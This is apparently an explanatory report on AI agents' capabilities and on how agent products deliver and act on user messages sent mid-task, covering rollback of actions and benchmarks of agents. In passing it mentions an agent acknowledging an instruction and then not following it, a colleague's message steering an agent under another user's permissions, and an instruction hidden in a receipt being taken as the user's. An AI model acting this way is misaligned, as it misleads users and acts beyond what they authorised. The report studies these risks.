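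METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

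The same proportional increase in the length of task an AI can complete is also a bigger advance at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

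METR has also measured what an agent gains from more time and money on a single problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By METR's very rough estimate, people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR tested six models with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. Agents were often cheaper for small improvements, but people did better as budgets grew.

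### Long work inside the AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

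In October, OpenAI's agents still succeeded on slightly under half of tasks that take two to four hours, even though METR had estimated that a model from February could handle tasks of about 12 hours. Part of the gap arises because the two figures are based on different people's working times. A specialist doing familiar work may need only a tenth of the time a capable newcomer would, so three hours of a researcher's work could correspond to a much longer benchmark task.

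In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that this can't explain all of it. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. The exact ratios may be off, because he compares the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from a general index of ability, not measured ones. It still seems right that agents handle shorter tasks at work than the chart projects, since real tasks are messier than benchmark ones.

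Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Across Google, AI generates 75% of new code, which developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. These figures are compatible because an agent can write every line of a change even if a person redirects it twice. The 88% covers help ranging from a short correction to hours of joint work, and it does not show how many changes would have failed without that help. Still, it suggests that an agent on a real team should expect someone to step in.

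### Whether agents learn on the job

A new colleague usually needs less steering in the third month than in the first week. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025) that AI models do not improve in this way, and that this is a huge obstacle to using them as employees. He had tried using models for jobs such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips, and found them only middling. He could adjust the prompt, but he could not give a model the steady feedback that turns a mediocre human editor into a good one. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner play one note, sending her away when she gets it wrong, and writing down advice for the next beginner.

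The usual reply is that notes, long context windows and better models will be enough. Aschenbrenner had already made part of this case in 2024 when he proposed onboarding models. Patel accepted that models pick up a user's preferences within a session, but he thought that condensing what they had learned into a written summary would work poorly outside programming, where less of what matters is in text.

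Notes clearly work for lessons that fit in a sentence, like the one Anthropic's lawyer had Claude Tag add to its standing instructions. A human assistant would have learned much the same thing, but the lesson came from the lawyer. The agents in BOBA-Bench could hardly tell their correct work from their mistakes, and an agent like that will record some false lessons if it writes its own. So learning through notes still depends on someone who knows the job and takes the time to say what went wrong.

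BOBA-Bench also somewhat supports Patel. The agents' failure rate per request did not fall over a chain, even though all 20 requests concerned the same project. But the agents kept no notes, so this shows only that they learned nothing from the code they had already written. The reply did not include a claim that they would.

The case for better models is stronger. Opus 5.5 completed twice as many perfect chains as Opus 4.8 after four months, and few people double their reliability that fast. A team that switches to each new model may gain more than it would from an agent that learned on the job. The new model has no more built-in information about the team's habits than the old one did, but it can use the notes the old one left.

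It is less clear whether notes can substitute for a year of experience in a role. METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, so a longer time horizon means an agent would make a better new hire, but it is little evidence of how the agent would do in its second year. Settling this would require keeping one model in the same job for several months, with and without notes, and checking whether its work was better in the last month than in the first.

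## How a new instruction reaches an agent that is already working

A model reads text only at the start of a model call. So if Priya writes to her agent in the middle of the three-day job, her message has to wait until the scaffold puts it into a prompt. Steering adds the message to the current turn, just before the next model call. Queueing holds it until the turn ends, then starts a new turn with it. Interrupting stops the current turn and starts on the newest message. Most of the products below offer all three and let the user choose with a key or a menu.

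### The order of events in steering

*Steering queue* describes the sequence for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people reach through chat programs such as WhatsApp and Slack. Suppose the agent is checking June's claims when Priya writes "leave out the directors".

1. The model produces one or more tool calls, for instance to open four receipts.
2. The scaffold runs all four calls to the end.
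3. The scaffold checks for waiting messages and adds Priya's to the prompt after the four results, as a message from the user.
4. The scaffold calls the model again, and the model reads the results and her message together.

The scaffold waits because each result must stay paired with the call that requested it. GitHub's Copilot agent follows much the same order.

A steering message can't stop a tool call that is already running. If the agent is sending an email while Priya types "don't email anyone yet", the email still goes out, and the model reads her message alongside the confirmation that it was sent.

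A newer version of OpenClaw's *Steering queue* lets a message stop some calls that haven't started. When calls run one after another, OpenClaw always runs the first, then checks for messages before each later one. If a message is waiting, OpenClaw skips the remaining calls and tells the model they did not run. When calls run in parallel, it skips none. Suppose the model produces six calls, each emailing a reminder to one claimant, and Priya objects during the second. If the calls run in sequence, the last four reminders stay unsent, but if they run in parallel, all six go out.

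To stop an action under way, the user normally has to interrupt the agent. Microsoft's *Get an agent back on track*, a guide for users of the code editor VS Code, recommends steering only when the agent's current actions are safe. It advises stopping the agent at once if it is about to run a destructive command, expose sensitive information or change an outside service. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the Esc key cancels the running tool call, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. An interruption will often come too late to stop an email, and it doesn't undo what the agent has already finished.

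### A message during a ten-minute test run

The choice matters more when a tool call takes a long time. Suppose Tom, a developer, asks an agent to fix three bugs in an online shop, first in the dates, then in the search, then in the payments. The agent fixes the date bug and, at minute 0, starts a test run that takes ten minutes. At minute 3, Tom writes "do the payment bug first". The other two bugs each take 15 minutes to fix and test.

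| How the scaffold handles Tom's message | Test run on the dates | Payment bug fixed | All work finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Ends at minute 10 | Minute 25 | Minute 40 |
| Queueing | Ends at minute 10 | Minute 40 | Minute 40 |
| Interrupting | Stops at minute 3, runs again from minute 18 to 28 | Minute 18 | Minute 43 |
| Moving the test run to the background | Ends at minute 10 | Minute 18 | Minute 33 |

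With steering, the message waits seven minutes. The model then reads it together with the test results and moves on to the payment bug without losing any work.

Queueing loses no work either, but it makes the message useless. The agent completes the turn in the original order, and Tom's message starts a new turn at minute 40, when the payment bug is already fixed. Queueing works well for an addition, such as "also update the help page", but not for a reprioritization, which changes what the agent should do first or how much effort each task should get.

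Interrupting gets the payment bug fixed seven minutes sooner than steering, but the agent has to restart the test run, losing three minutes of testing. It could also drop Tom's earlier request, which is still in the history, because the new turn begins with a message that mentions only payments. An agent that treats this message as the whole job will stop at minute 18, with the date fix untested and the search still broken.

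Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes the option in the last row. If Tom presses Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code, the test run continues in the background while the model reads his message right away in the same turn. If the agent is doing something that can't move to the background, the same shortcut interrupts the turn. The times in the table assume that the test run and the new work don't interfere. If the agent edits the payment code while the tests are still using the same files, a failure at minute 8 could come from either change.

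OpenClaw has a "Send now" link that stops a running tool, if the tool allows it, without ending the turn. Tom would still lose three minutes of testing, but the agent would continue the turn that began with all three bugs. If the test run took only ten seconds, he would hardly notice the difference between steering and interrupting.

### Defaults, and what the labels mean

GitHub advises programmers who build on Copilot to queue most messages, because queueing is predictable and doesn't risk disrupting work in progress. It recommends steering when the agent is doing the wrong thing, and keeping those corrections short. Many steering messages in quick succession can lower the quality of the turn, it warns, so for a large change of direction it suggests stopping the turn and starting over. GitHub gives no measurements to support this advice. The advice makes sense for additions, but queueing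 would have defeated the purpose of Tom's message, even though the message was short and didn't correct a mistake by the agent.

Most of the other products steer by default. OpenClaw does, and Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes the same default for Replit's app-building agent. Replit's users can also reorder, edit or delete queued messages, or move one into the current turn. Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, also steers by default, according to Kiro's *Queue steering*, updated in August 2026. Kiro delivers the message at the next "safe point", without interrupting an action in progress. If the user presses Esc while the message is still waiting, Kiro cancels the current work and sends the message as a new prompt. In Codex's command-line program, Enter steers and Tab queues, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*.

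GitHub's own products don't all follow its advice. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that users of Copilot's command-line program could steer or queue messages. In that program's documentation on steering agents, however, GitHub treats every message sent during work as steering and states that there is no separate queue. The version of Copilot that runs on GitHub's servers applies a new message after the current tool call, and GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* adds that each steering message uses some of the customer's paid credits.

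The labels can also be misleading. Claude Code marks a message as queued even when the model will read it within the same turn, as soon as the running tool calls finish. In VS Code, steering makes the agent finish its current tool call, end its response and start on the new message, according to Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code*. This is closer to interrupting the current turn than to adding a message to it.

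A user on OpenAI's forum found that steering in the Codex app behaved like queueing. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes steering as adding input to the active turn, and gives the example "Actually focus on failing tests first". But in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, the user sent "go" five times while Codex was still responding, and Codex finished its turn before handling the messages one by one. The user found this useful for lining up the stages of a job in advance.

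This is one person's report about one app, and timing might explain it. If the model was already writing its final reply, the turn had no further model call for the messages to join, so steering would have looked the same as queueing.

### When delivery gets complicated

A steering message can arrive just as the turn is ending. Copilot's scaffold then moves it to the front of the queue, ahead of tasks the user queued earlier, and Kiro sends it as an ordinary prompt. Codex requires a steering request to identify the turn it applies to. If that turn is no longer active, the request fails, and the program that sent it has to handle the failure. This is less convenient, but it can keep an instruction such as "Use the other spreadsheet" from being applied to the turn after the one Priya was watching, where it may be wrong.

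A queued message may also wait longer than the user expects. Replit's agent starts queued messages automatically only while the user has the project open on a computer or phone. Someone who queues three tasks and closes the laptop for the night may find all three still waiting in the morning.

In the earlier version of OpenClaw, if several people write during the same tool call, the model receives all their messages in order of arrival, each with its sender's name, before it chooses its next action. The scaffold doesn't determine whose message takes priority. If the team has set OpenClaw to interrupt, the newest message replaces the current work. With the "collect" setting, OpenClaw waits for the work to end and then combines compatible messages into one new turn. By default, OpenClaw's *Command queue* holds up to 20 messages, and beyond that it replaces the oldest with short summaries.

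When several people steer an agent, one of them can also influence actions that they couldn't have ordered themselves. In the newer version of OpenClaw, a colleague's message can join a turn that Priya started, and the agent continues to work with Priya's permissions, which may include opening a folder that only she may read. A team can turn this off, and the colleague's message then waits for its own turn.

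Compaction can also delay a message. When a user manually starts a compaction in Codex, Codex rejects steering until the compaction finishes, and OpenClaw holds the message until then. If compaction happens during one of OpenClaw's own turns, that turn can still accept messages.

The bigger risk comes after delivery, when the next compaction summarizes the message with the rest of the history. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. It recommends putting lasting rules in a file of standing instructions, so Priya's £20 rule belongs there.

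A message to the lead agent doesn't automatically reach sub-agents already working, so they follow their old instructions until the lead agent passes the change on or stops them. For example, OpenClaw's steering command, described in *Steer*, affects only the current session's own work. With Codex, the user can ask the lead agent to steer or stop a running sub-agent, according to OpenAI's guide to sub-agents. Otherwise, Codex waits for all the results it requested before giving a combined answer.

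### Delivering a message and changing the work

A message can easily seem to have arrived when it hasn't. According to OpenClaw, the running agent may not have taken in Priya's message even if OpenClaw has displayed it and confirmed that it was saved. When OpenClaw passes a message to Codex, even a record of it in the conversation's history doesn't prove that a later model call included it.

The scaffold delivers a new message by adding text to the prompt, which doesn't change the files or the agent's permissions. In Codex, a request to steer can't change the working folder or the limits on what the agent may access. If Priya writes "don't email anyone", the agent can still send email, and whether it does depends on how the model responds to her sentence. OpenClaw warns that asking the agent in ordinary words to stop doesn't confirm that it has stopped. The stop command takes a separate route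 and reports what happened.

Kiro's agent is supposed to acknowledge how it handled each steering message. This helps, but an agent can acknowledge an instruction and then not follow it. If Tom's agent replied at minute 10 that it would fix the payment bug first, he would still have to check whether it opened the payment code or the search code next.

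## Kinds of change and how much finished work can be undone

After a new message reaches the model, the agent has to work out how much of its earlier work is still usable. Suppose Priya asks her agent to arrange a two-night trip to Edinburgh for Omar, one of the directors, and something changes when the agent is halfway through. The table gives a sensible response to each kind of change.

| Change | Example | Keep | Drop or undo | Redo or check | Pause |
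|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "He also needs a taxi to the hotel" | All earlier requirements and work | Usually nothing | The total cost | Nothing |
| Correction | "The meeting is on the 14th, not the 12th" | Work that doesn't depend on the date | Bookings for the wrong days | The searches and bookings | Nothing |
| Retraction | "The hotel doesn't need a gym after all" | Everything else, including a hotel already booked | The condition | Perhaps the hotel search, if nothing is booked yet | Nothing |
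| Cancellation | "The trip is off" | A record of bookings and refunds | All bookings and remaining work | Whether each refund arrives | Nothing |
| Reprioritization | "Do the board papers first" | All requirements and finished work | Nothing | Prices and availability, on returning to the trip | The rest of the trip |
| Change in the surroundings | The airline cancels the flight | Priya's requirements | The old flight details | Whatever relied on that flight | Steps that need a new flight |

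*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines additions, corrections and retractions in much the same way for agents that use websites. None of the messages in its tests invalidates work the agent has already done, so the agent can carry on with better information. Priya's correction is harder to handle because the agent may already have paid for the wrong nights.

When a task is cancelled, what the agent has to do depends on how far it has got. *Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots* (2024) distinguishes dropping a task, which needs no cleanup, from aborting it, which does. If the agent has only searched for flights, it can drop the trip. Once it has booked something, it has to cancel the booking and remove the trip from Omar's calendar.

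An agent's environment may change without any message to the agent. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists expired credentials, failed tool calls and out-of-date information alongside user corrections as reasons to replace work in progress. An agent notices some of these only if it checks, and it may have to check twice, since a hotel room can sell out between the search and the payment.

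### Leaving a paused task resumable

When Priya reprioritizes, the agent has nothing to undo, but it has to stop in a state from which it can resume, because she still wants the trip. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between pausing and correcting work on the servers that run models. Paused work stays valid and can continue later, while a correction replaces the old work with a new version, and the server must then block any leftover output from the old one. An agent that treats "do the board papers first" as a correction will abandon the trip.

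Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, describe the right order of events for robots that move around a home. Suppose a robot has tasks *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and an urgent job *Y* arrives during task *xₖ*. The robot should then do

*x*₁, …, *xₖ* → *Y* → *xₖ*₊₁, …, *xₙ*

The robot finishes its current task, does the urgent job *Y*, and resumes at the next unfinished task on its original list. It plans from where it is now, without returning to where it was before the interruption. If a third job interrupts *Y*, the robot finishes that job, then *Y*, then the original list.

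Priya's agent should do much the same. If it is in the middle of paying for the hotel, it should finish the payment before turning to the board papers. When it returns to the trip, it should search for flights again, because the fares will have changed. The robots' task is easier in one respect, because the benchmark repeats the next unfinished instruction when they resume, while Priya is unlikely to repeat hers.

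Switching between tasks can make agents less likely to finish them, even when all their files are saved. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested each of seven coding agents on 200 programming tasks, once without interruption and once with stages of four other unfinished tasks in between. Every task had its own copy of the code, so no partial work was lost or overwritten. The agents' completion rate was still 11.5 percentage points lower on average when they had to switch. They mixed up the requirements of different tasks and lost track of what remained to be done.

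Chang and colleagues then added software that selected the history relevant to the current task and kept notes on its goal, limits, progress and pending work. This raised the share of interrupted tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed from 31.5% to 47%, about the same as its share without interruptions. Most of the gain came from selecting the history, and the notes added 4.5 percentage points.

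An agent can also forget the paused work. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents, counts a priority change as fully handled only if the agent reports the urgent result first and then all the others. The agents often left out some of the other results.

An agent sometimes has to do a little work on a task before pausing it. If it has a hotel room on hold until six o'clock and must switch to board papers that will take until eight, it should first confirm the room or extend the hold.

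### What an agent can take back

The other changes may require the agent to undo something. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) offers a theory of what this takes. It starts from the claim that all current agents treat a task as a closed transaction, in which the user either waits for the result or interrupts and loses all progress. It also claims that no existing framework, including LangGraph, natively supports changes mid-task.

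Product documentation from 2026 contradicts the broad claim. The paper making that claim came out in April, three months after GitHub announced steering for Copilot's command-line program. LangChain's *Double texting* describes four ways to handle a second message during a run: reject it, queue it, interrupt the run but keep its progress, or roll everything back. The narrower claim about LangGraph is better supported, because LangChain offers these options only in its paid deployment product, not in the open-source framework. *KAIJU* (2026), a research system also from April, accepts messages while working and decides whether to continue, conclude or plan again.

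Zhai and colleagues add a method that these descriptions lack for deciding which earlier actions a new instruction has made wrong. They separate what the agent knows from what it has done to the world. What it knows is text in its context, which the scaffold can always cut back to an earlier point. Whether its effects on the world can be undone depends on the action, and they sort actions into four classes.

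- **Idempotent** actions change nothing, such as reading a file or searching for flights. The word usually has a wider meaning: an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent in that sense, but it does change something.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. The agent can delete a file it has created.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but the agent can make them good at a cost. It can cancel a booking for a fee, or send a correction after a mistaken email.
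- **Irreversible** actions can't be made good at any acceptable cost, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

The classes come from databases. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces compensation to "sagas", which split a long transaction into smaller ones and pair each with an operation that undoes its side effects.

Zhai and colleagues conclude from these definitions that an agent's flexibility is limited by the reversibility of its actions. If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action, the agent has to pay to put it right, however good its model is. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction. This conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, but a manager can use it to decide where to look for savings. Booking a hotel with free cancellation makes a change cheaper, but even a better model can't unsend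 an email.

They also measure how adaptable a task is by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that an agent with fewer such tools will take more actions that are hard to undo. This inference holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. For example, an agent with one tool for reading files and another for sending email may read 200 files and send only one email.

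### The earliest-conflict rule

For Zhai and colleagues, the cost of adapting to a change has two parts:

adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of abandoned work

The agent chooses how many steps to keep from the start of the task and rolls back the rest. The paper's rule is to roll back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. This rule relies on three assumptions. The first is that the kept steps are compatible with the new instruction if all the compensable and irreversible actions among them are. The second and third are that rolling back further never reduces the compensation needed or the amount of work abandoned.

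To prove this, let *b* be the earliest conflicting step and *k* the number of steps the agent keeps. If *k* is *b* or more, the agent keeps a conflicting action, which the first assumption rules out, so *k* can be at most *b* − 1. A smaller *k* adds steps to the rollback, and by the other two assumptions this can't lower either cost. Therefore *k* = *b* − 1 is optimal.

Zhai and colleagues also say that this is the only choice with the lowest cost, which doesn't quite follow. If discarding an extra step adds no cost, two rollback points tie, though this doesn't affect the rule.

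Their algorithm, the Revision Absorber, puts the rule into practice.

1. It goes through the compensable and irreversible actions in order and asks a model whether each still fits the instructions. It stops at the first that doesn't.
2. From that action to the end of the history, it reverses every reversible action and compensates every compensable one. It passes irreversible ones to a fallback routine.
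3. It cuts the agent's context back to just before the conflict and has the agent plan again, with the new instruction and the current state of the world.

If the scan finds no conflict, the agent keeps everything and continues with the new instruction.

### Testing the rule on a trip

Suppose the agent has taken ten steps to arrange Omar's trip when Priya writes, "He'd rather take the train." Only the flight and hotel bookings cost money to undo, but each abandoned step also wastes £2 of computing and waiting.

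| Step | Action | Class | Cost to undo | Still right for a train trip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read Omar's calendar | Idempotent | None | Yes |
| 2 | Search for flights | Idempotent | None | No longer needed |
| 3 | Save an itinerary with the 8:10 flight | Reversible | None | No |
| 4 | Book the flight | Compensable | £40 | No |
| 5 | Search for hotels | Idempotent | None | Yes |
| 6 | Save a shortlist of hotels | Reversible | None | Yes |
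| 7 | Pay for a hotel | Compensable | £90 | Yes |
| 8 | Save an estimate of the total cost | Reversible | None | No |
| 9 | Read the expense policy | Idempotent | None | Yes |
| 10 | Add the hotel to Omar's calendar | Reversible | None | Yes |

The earliest conflict is the flight in step 4, so under the rule the agent keeps the first three steps. Abandoning the other seven costs £14 and cancelling the flight and hotel costs £130, a total of £144. A full restart would cost £150, and keeping only two steps would cost £146. Keeping four would leave Omar with a flight he doesn't want. The theorem is correct here, since no other rollback point is cheaper.

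Instead of choosing a rollback point, the agent could cancel the flight, replace the itinerary and the estimate, and keep the hotel. That would cost £48, made up of £40 for the flight and £8 for four abandoned steps, including the flight search. The rule costs three times as much, mostly because it cancels a hotel booking the agent could have kept. The agent would then have to book a room again, perhaps at a higher price, and the adaptation cost doesn't include that.

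The rule also leaves a mistake in the itinerary from step 3, which still lists the 8:10 flight. The scan checks only compensable and irreversible actions, and the rollback starts after step 3. The rollback removes the wrong estimate in step 8 only because that step comes later. If Priya had written before the agent booked anything, the scan would have found no conflict. The agent might notice the old itinerary when it plans again, but the algorithm doesn't require it to check, so Omar could open the file and go to the airport for the 8:10 flight.

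Zhai and colleagues discuss their assumptions in an appendix, but the discussion doesn't resolve either problem. They call it a reasonable approximation that idempotent and reversible actions don't limit later plans, because a model can redo its reasoning after its context is cut back. This assumes that the wrong itinerary won't occur. They add that the model's compatibility check can take into account relevant information from idempotent actions, but the algorithm never runs that check on a reversible action. In the hotel case, the only exception they consider is a discount for compensating several actions together, and they don't discuss repairing only the conflicting steps.

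The paper's general definition of a response would allow this, since the agent may use any sequence of actions to undo or soften the effects of what it rolls back. Parts of the text even describe the algorithm as compensating only the earliest conflict, but the algorithm as written compensates everything after it.

### The StreamBench results

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on StreamBench, which has three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The first compensable action comes at step 9. Right after the agent takes its first compensable or irreversible action, it receives a message that contradicts that action. For example, after the agent sends a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asks for an outdoor barbecue.

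The main experiment had 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, a December 2024 model that newer ones have since surpassed. A second copy of DeepSeek scored the results from 1 to 5, based on the agent's report and what it had actually sent and booked. "Priority shift" is the paper's name for a reprioritization.

| Response to the message | Quality, all changes | Wasted steps, all changes | Quality, priority shifts | Wasted steps, priority shifts |
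|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows of the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 3.50 | 0 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 3.11 | 0.9 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.22 | 15.5 |
| Add the message and continue | 2.78 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Ignore the message | 1.99 | 0 | 1.07 | 0 |

Overall, the Absorber produced work of about the same quality as a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. That ratio depends heavily on when the message arrives. It always comes straight after the action it contradicts, so the Absorber has only about one step to discard, while a restart discards everything. This timing also rules out cases like Omar's hotel, where a good booking follows a bad one. In simulations without a language model, the Absorber's waste rose to 2.1 steps when the message came after all the costly actions, compared with 7.7 for a restart.

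Although the Absorber wasted fewer steps, it also used more tokens than a full restart, about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000.

The results for priority shifts are harder to interpret. The Absorber beat simply adding the message by 0.18 points, less than its overall lead of 0.29. Ignoring the message scored 1.07, the worst result for any kind of change, so the judge clearly penalized agents that kept the old order. But these priority shifts, like the other messages, contradicted something the agent had just done. Priya's request for the board papers first contradicts nothing, so the Absorber would do the same as an agent that adds the message and continues. The Absorber's algorithm has no step for recording a paused task.

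Other figures in the paper further weaken the case for the Absorber. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the message (2.08) and worse than restarting (2.48). When all the tools were idempotent or reversible, the Absorber and the agent that just added the message both scored 3.70, as expected, since the scan had nothing to check. A full restart scored 3.93, perhaps because it removes outdated files, though the gap is small. The breakdown by tools is also hard to reconcile with the overall results. Adding the message and continuing scores 2.78 overall but between 2.78 and 3.70 in the four groups, so the overall score should be higher if both sets of figures cover the same runs.

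### Repairing only what the change affects

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, criticize earliest-conflict rollback for discarding later work that is still good. Their software records the information each step reads, down to a single field such as a budget. When a change arrives, the software finds the steps that read the changed information and every step that used their results. It stops or skips those steps and redoes the ones the job still needs. It keeps the work the change didn't affect. It also waits to take outside actions, such as sending emails, until it has checked that no later change has made them wrong.

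In two test applications, this took 31% to 44% fewer model calls than redoing everything after the earliest conflict, when both methods used the same records of what each step had read. The result always matched that of a restart with the latest instructions. But the user didn't get it much sooner. The median time fell by 5.9% in one application, and replays of real code reviews showed no clear difference, because the steps that determined the total time often had to run again anyway.

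Real changes are often less local than Priya's. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that people had sent while a coding agent was working, and 20 of them changed the task. Ten of those mainly required redoing everything after some point, and three affected the whole job or a chain of steps. Only six seemed to leave a separate branch of the work untouched. The researchers chose the messages for variety, so these numbers don't show how common each case is.

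Selective repair also requires knowing what depends on what. The agent may have chosen Omar's hotel because it was near the airport. If it never recorded that reason, the hotel will look unaffected by the switch to a train, even though Omar will now spend an hour getting to his meeting. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) recommends combining the dependencies in the agent's plan with observations of what it read, and rechecking more widely when in doubt. It cites a database method that first deletes everything a change might affect, then restores whatever still has support. This works well for a list of conclusions but poorly for a paid booking, so the agent can instead mark the hotel as doubtful, look for another reason to keep it, such as a short walk to the meeting, and cancel only if it finds none.

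When REVISE can't determine what a step depends on, it redoes everything after the earliest safe point, or restarts. In one set of tests, it redid half of the active work when it had complete dependency records, 82% when it had records for half the steps, and all of it when it had none. Complete records will be hard to get from an agent like Codex, which sends its entire history with every model call, so each step's input includes all the earlier steps.

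Going back to fix an early step can be unsafe. *DART* (2026) blocks a local rollback if later steps that will stay in place have already used that step's result. For example, if Omar's assistant has booked a taxi from the saved itinerary, the agent can restore the old file, but somebody still has to change the taxi booking.

### When undoing gets harder

The class of an action can change after the agent takes it. A hotel room may be free to cancel until Friday, cost one night's rate until Monday, and be non-refundable after that. Zhai and colleagues don't account for this change because they give each action a single class. *MemTX* (2026), a system for correcting an agent's memory, has the same limitation, and its example is a refund that the agent can stop only until it settles. An agent that records the deadline with each booking can tell what a change would cost today.

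The order in which an agent undoes actions also matters. The Absorber works forward from the earliest conflict, whereas *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier agent system that, like many sagas, compensates in reverse order. Reverse order is usually safer when later actions depend on earlier ones. If the agent added a paid seat to Omar's flight, it should claim the seat refund before cancelling the ticket, because the airline may not accept the claim afterwards.

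Compensation may also need permission. Priya's agent might be allowed to book hotels but not to accept a £90 cancellation fee, and a correction sent to a client could reveal more than the original mistake. Such cases have had little attention so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works included some form of rollback.

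The easiest precaution is to put off actions that are hard to undo. Priya could tell the agent to finish the searches and drafts first, hold a refundable room, and show her the plan before paying for anything non-refundable. However, the fare may go up while she reads the plan.

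## Tests in which users change their minds

An agent with every tool it needs to undo its work can still continue the old task because its model hasn't properly accounted for the user's new message. Three experiments published between October 2025 and April 2026 tested how models respond to such messages in increasingly realistic settings: math and programming problems, customer service conversations, and websites. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the kinds of mistakes the tested models made are now more informative than their scores.

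### Updates in the middle of a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which can take several minutes on a hard problem. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested what happens when the user changes the problem during that time. They let each model solve a problem undisturbed and measured the length of its working. Then they cut the working off at a set point between 10% and 90% of that length, inserted an update, and let the model continue.

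The model needed the update to get the right answer. In one programming problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to *y*, and the update corrects the range to 1 to *y*. For the math problems, the researchers had GPT-5 alter a detail of a published problem, and the update restored the original detail. Models that saw only the altered versions almost never gave the original answers, so they weren't reciting memorized answers.

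The main tests used three fairly small models with public weights: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Later updates generally reduced accuracy more, by as much as 60% when they came late in the reasoning, presumably because the model had already based more of its work on the old detail.

When the update came 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the resulting errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. In these cases, the model treats the update as possibly wrong, returns to the original wording, and keeps solving the old problem, even though it had been told that the user might send updates. The 80% figure is approximate because GPT-5 classified the errors, though its labels matched human labels in 88% of the 50 cases checked. GPT-OSS, however, showed very little self-doubt.

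The other two failures occurred when the user changed the time available but not the problem. When told to answer faster, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy on harder problems by up to 30%. GPT-OSS-20B did this in about 31% of runs on competition math when the message came 30% of the way through, but in fewer than 5% when it came at 90%. When Wu and colleagues forced a model to answer immediately, it often kept reasoning inside the answer, which they call reasoning leakage. Some answers were ten times as long as usual, and in programming tasks the models wrote their reasoning in code comments.

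The researchers reduced the models' self-doubt by adding a few sentences to the prompt after the update. These were written in the model's own voice and said that it had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of math problems. It narrowed the loss on competition math and programming, but Qwen3 in particular still handled changes to programming problems badly. A reworded version worked about as well. With the added sentences, the models usually needed less additional reasoning than a fresh start would have taken.

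A scaffold could add the same sentences to each message from Priya, but only after verifying that she sent it. Otherwise, the agent could treat an instruction hidden in a receipt as if it came from her.

Agent products add a new message between model calls, whereas the experiment inserted it in the middle of the model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues also tried closing the reasoning and adding the update as a user message. This worked better than inserting the update without the extra sentences, but slightly worse than inserting it with them. Self-doubt may therefore be less common in agents than the main results suggest. However, an agent may also have to cancel bookings or undo other actions, which solving a math problem does not require.

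The researchers couldn't run the same test on the leading commercial models, whose developers don't let outsiders edit the reasoning. Instead, they turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's own reasoning and had it write out its working in the answer. All three failures appeared, but the model was much weaker than usual under these conditions.

### Customers with several requests

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that talk to customers and use a company's software. It has 315 tasks: 50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail. A model plays the customer, with one of five personalities, and works through a list of goals that the agent can't see. A bank customer might confirm her identity, then ask about recent transactions, then dispute a charge.

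The benchmark has four measures:

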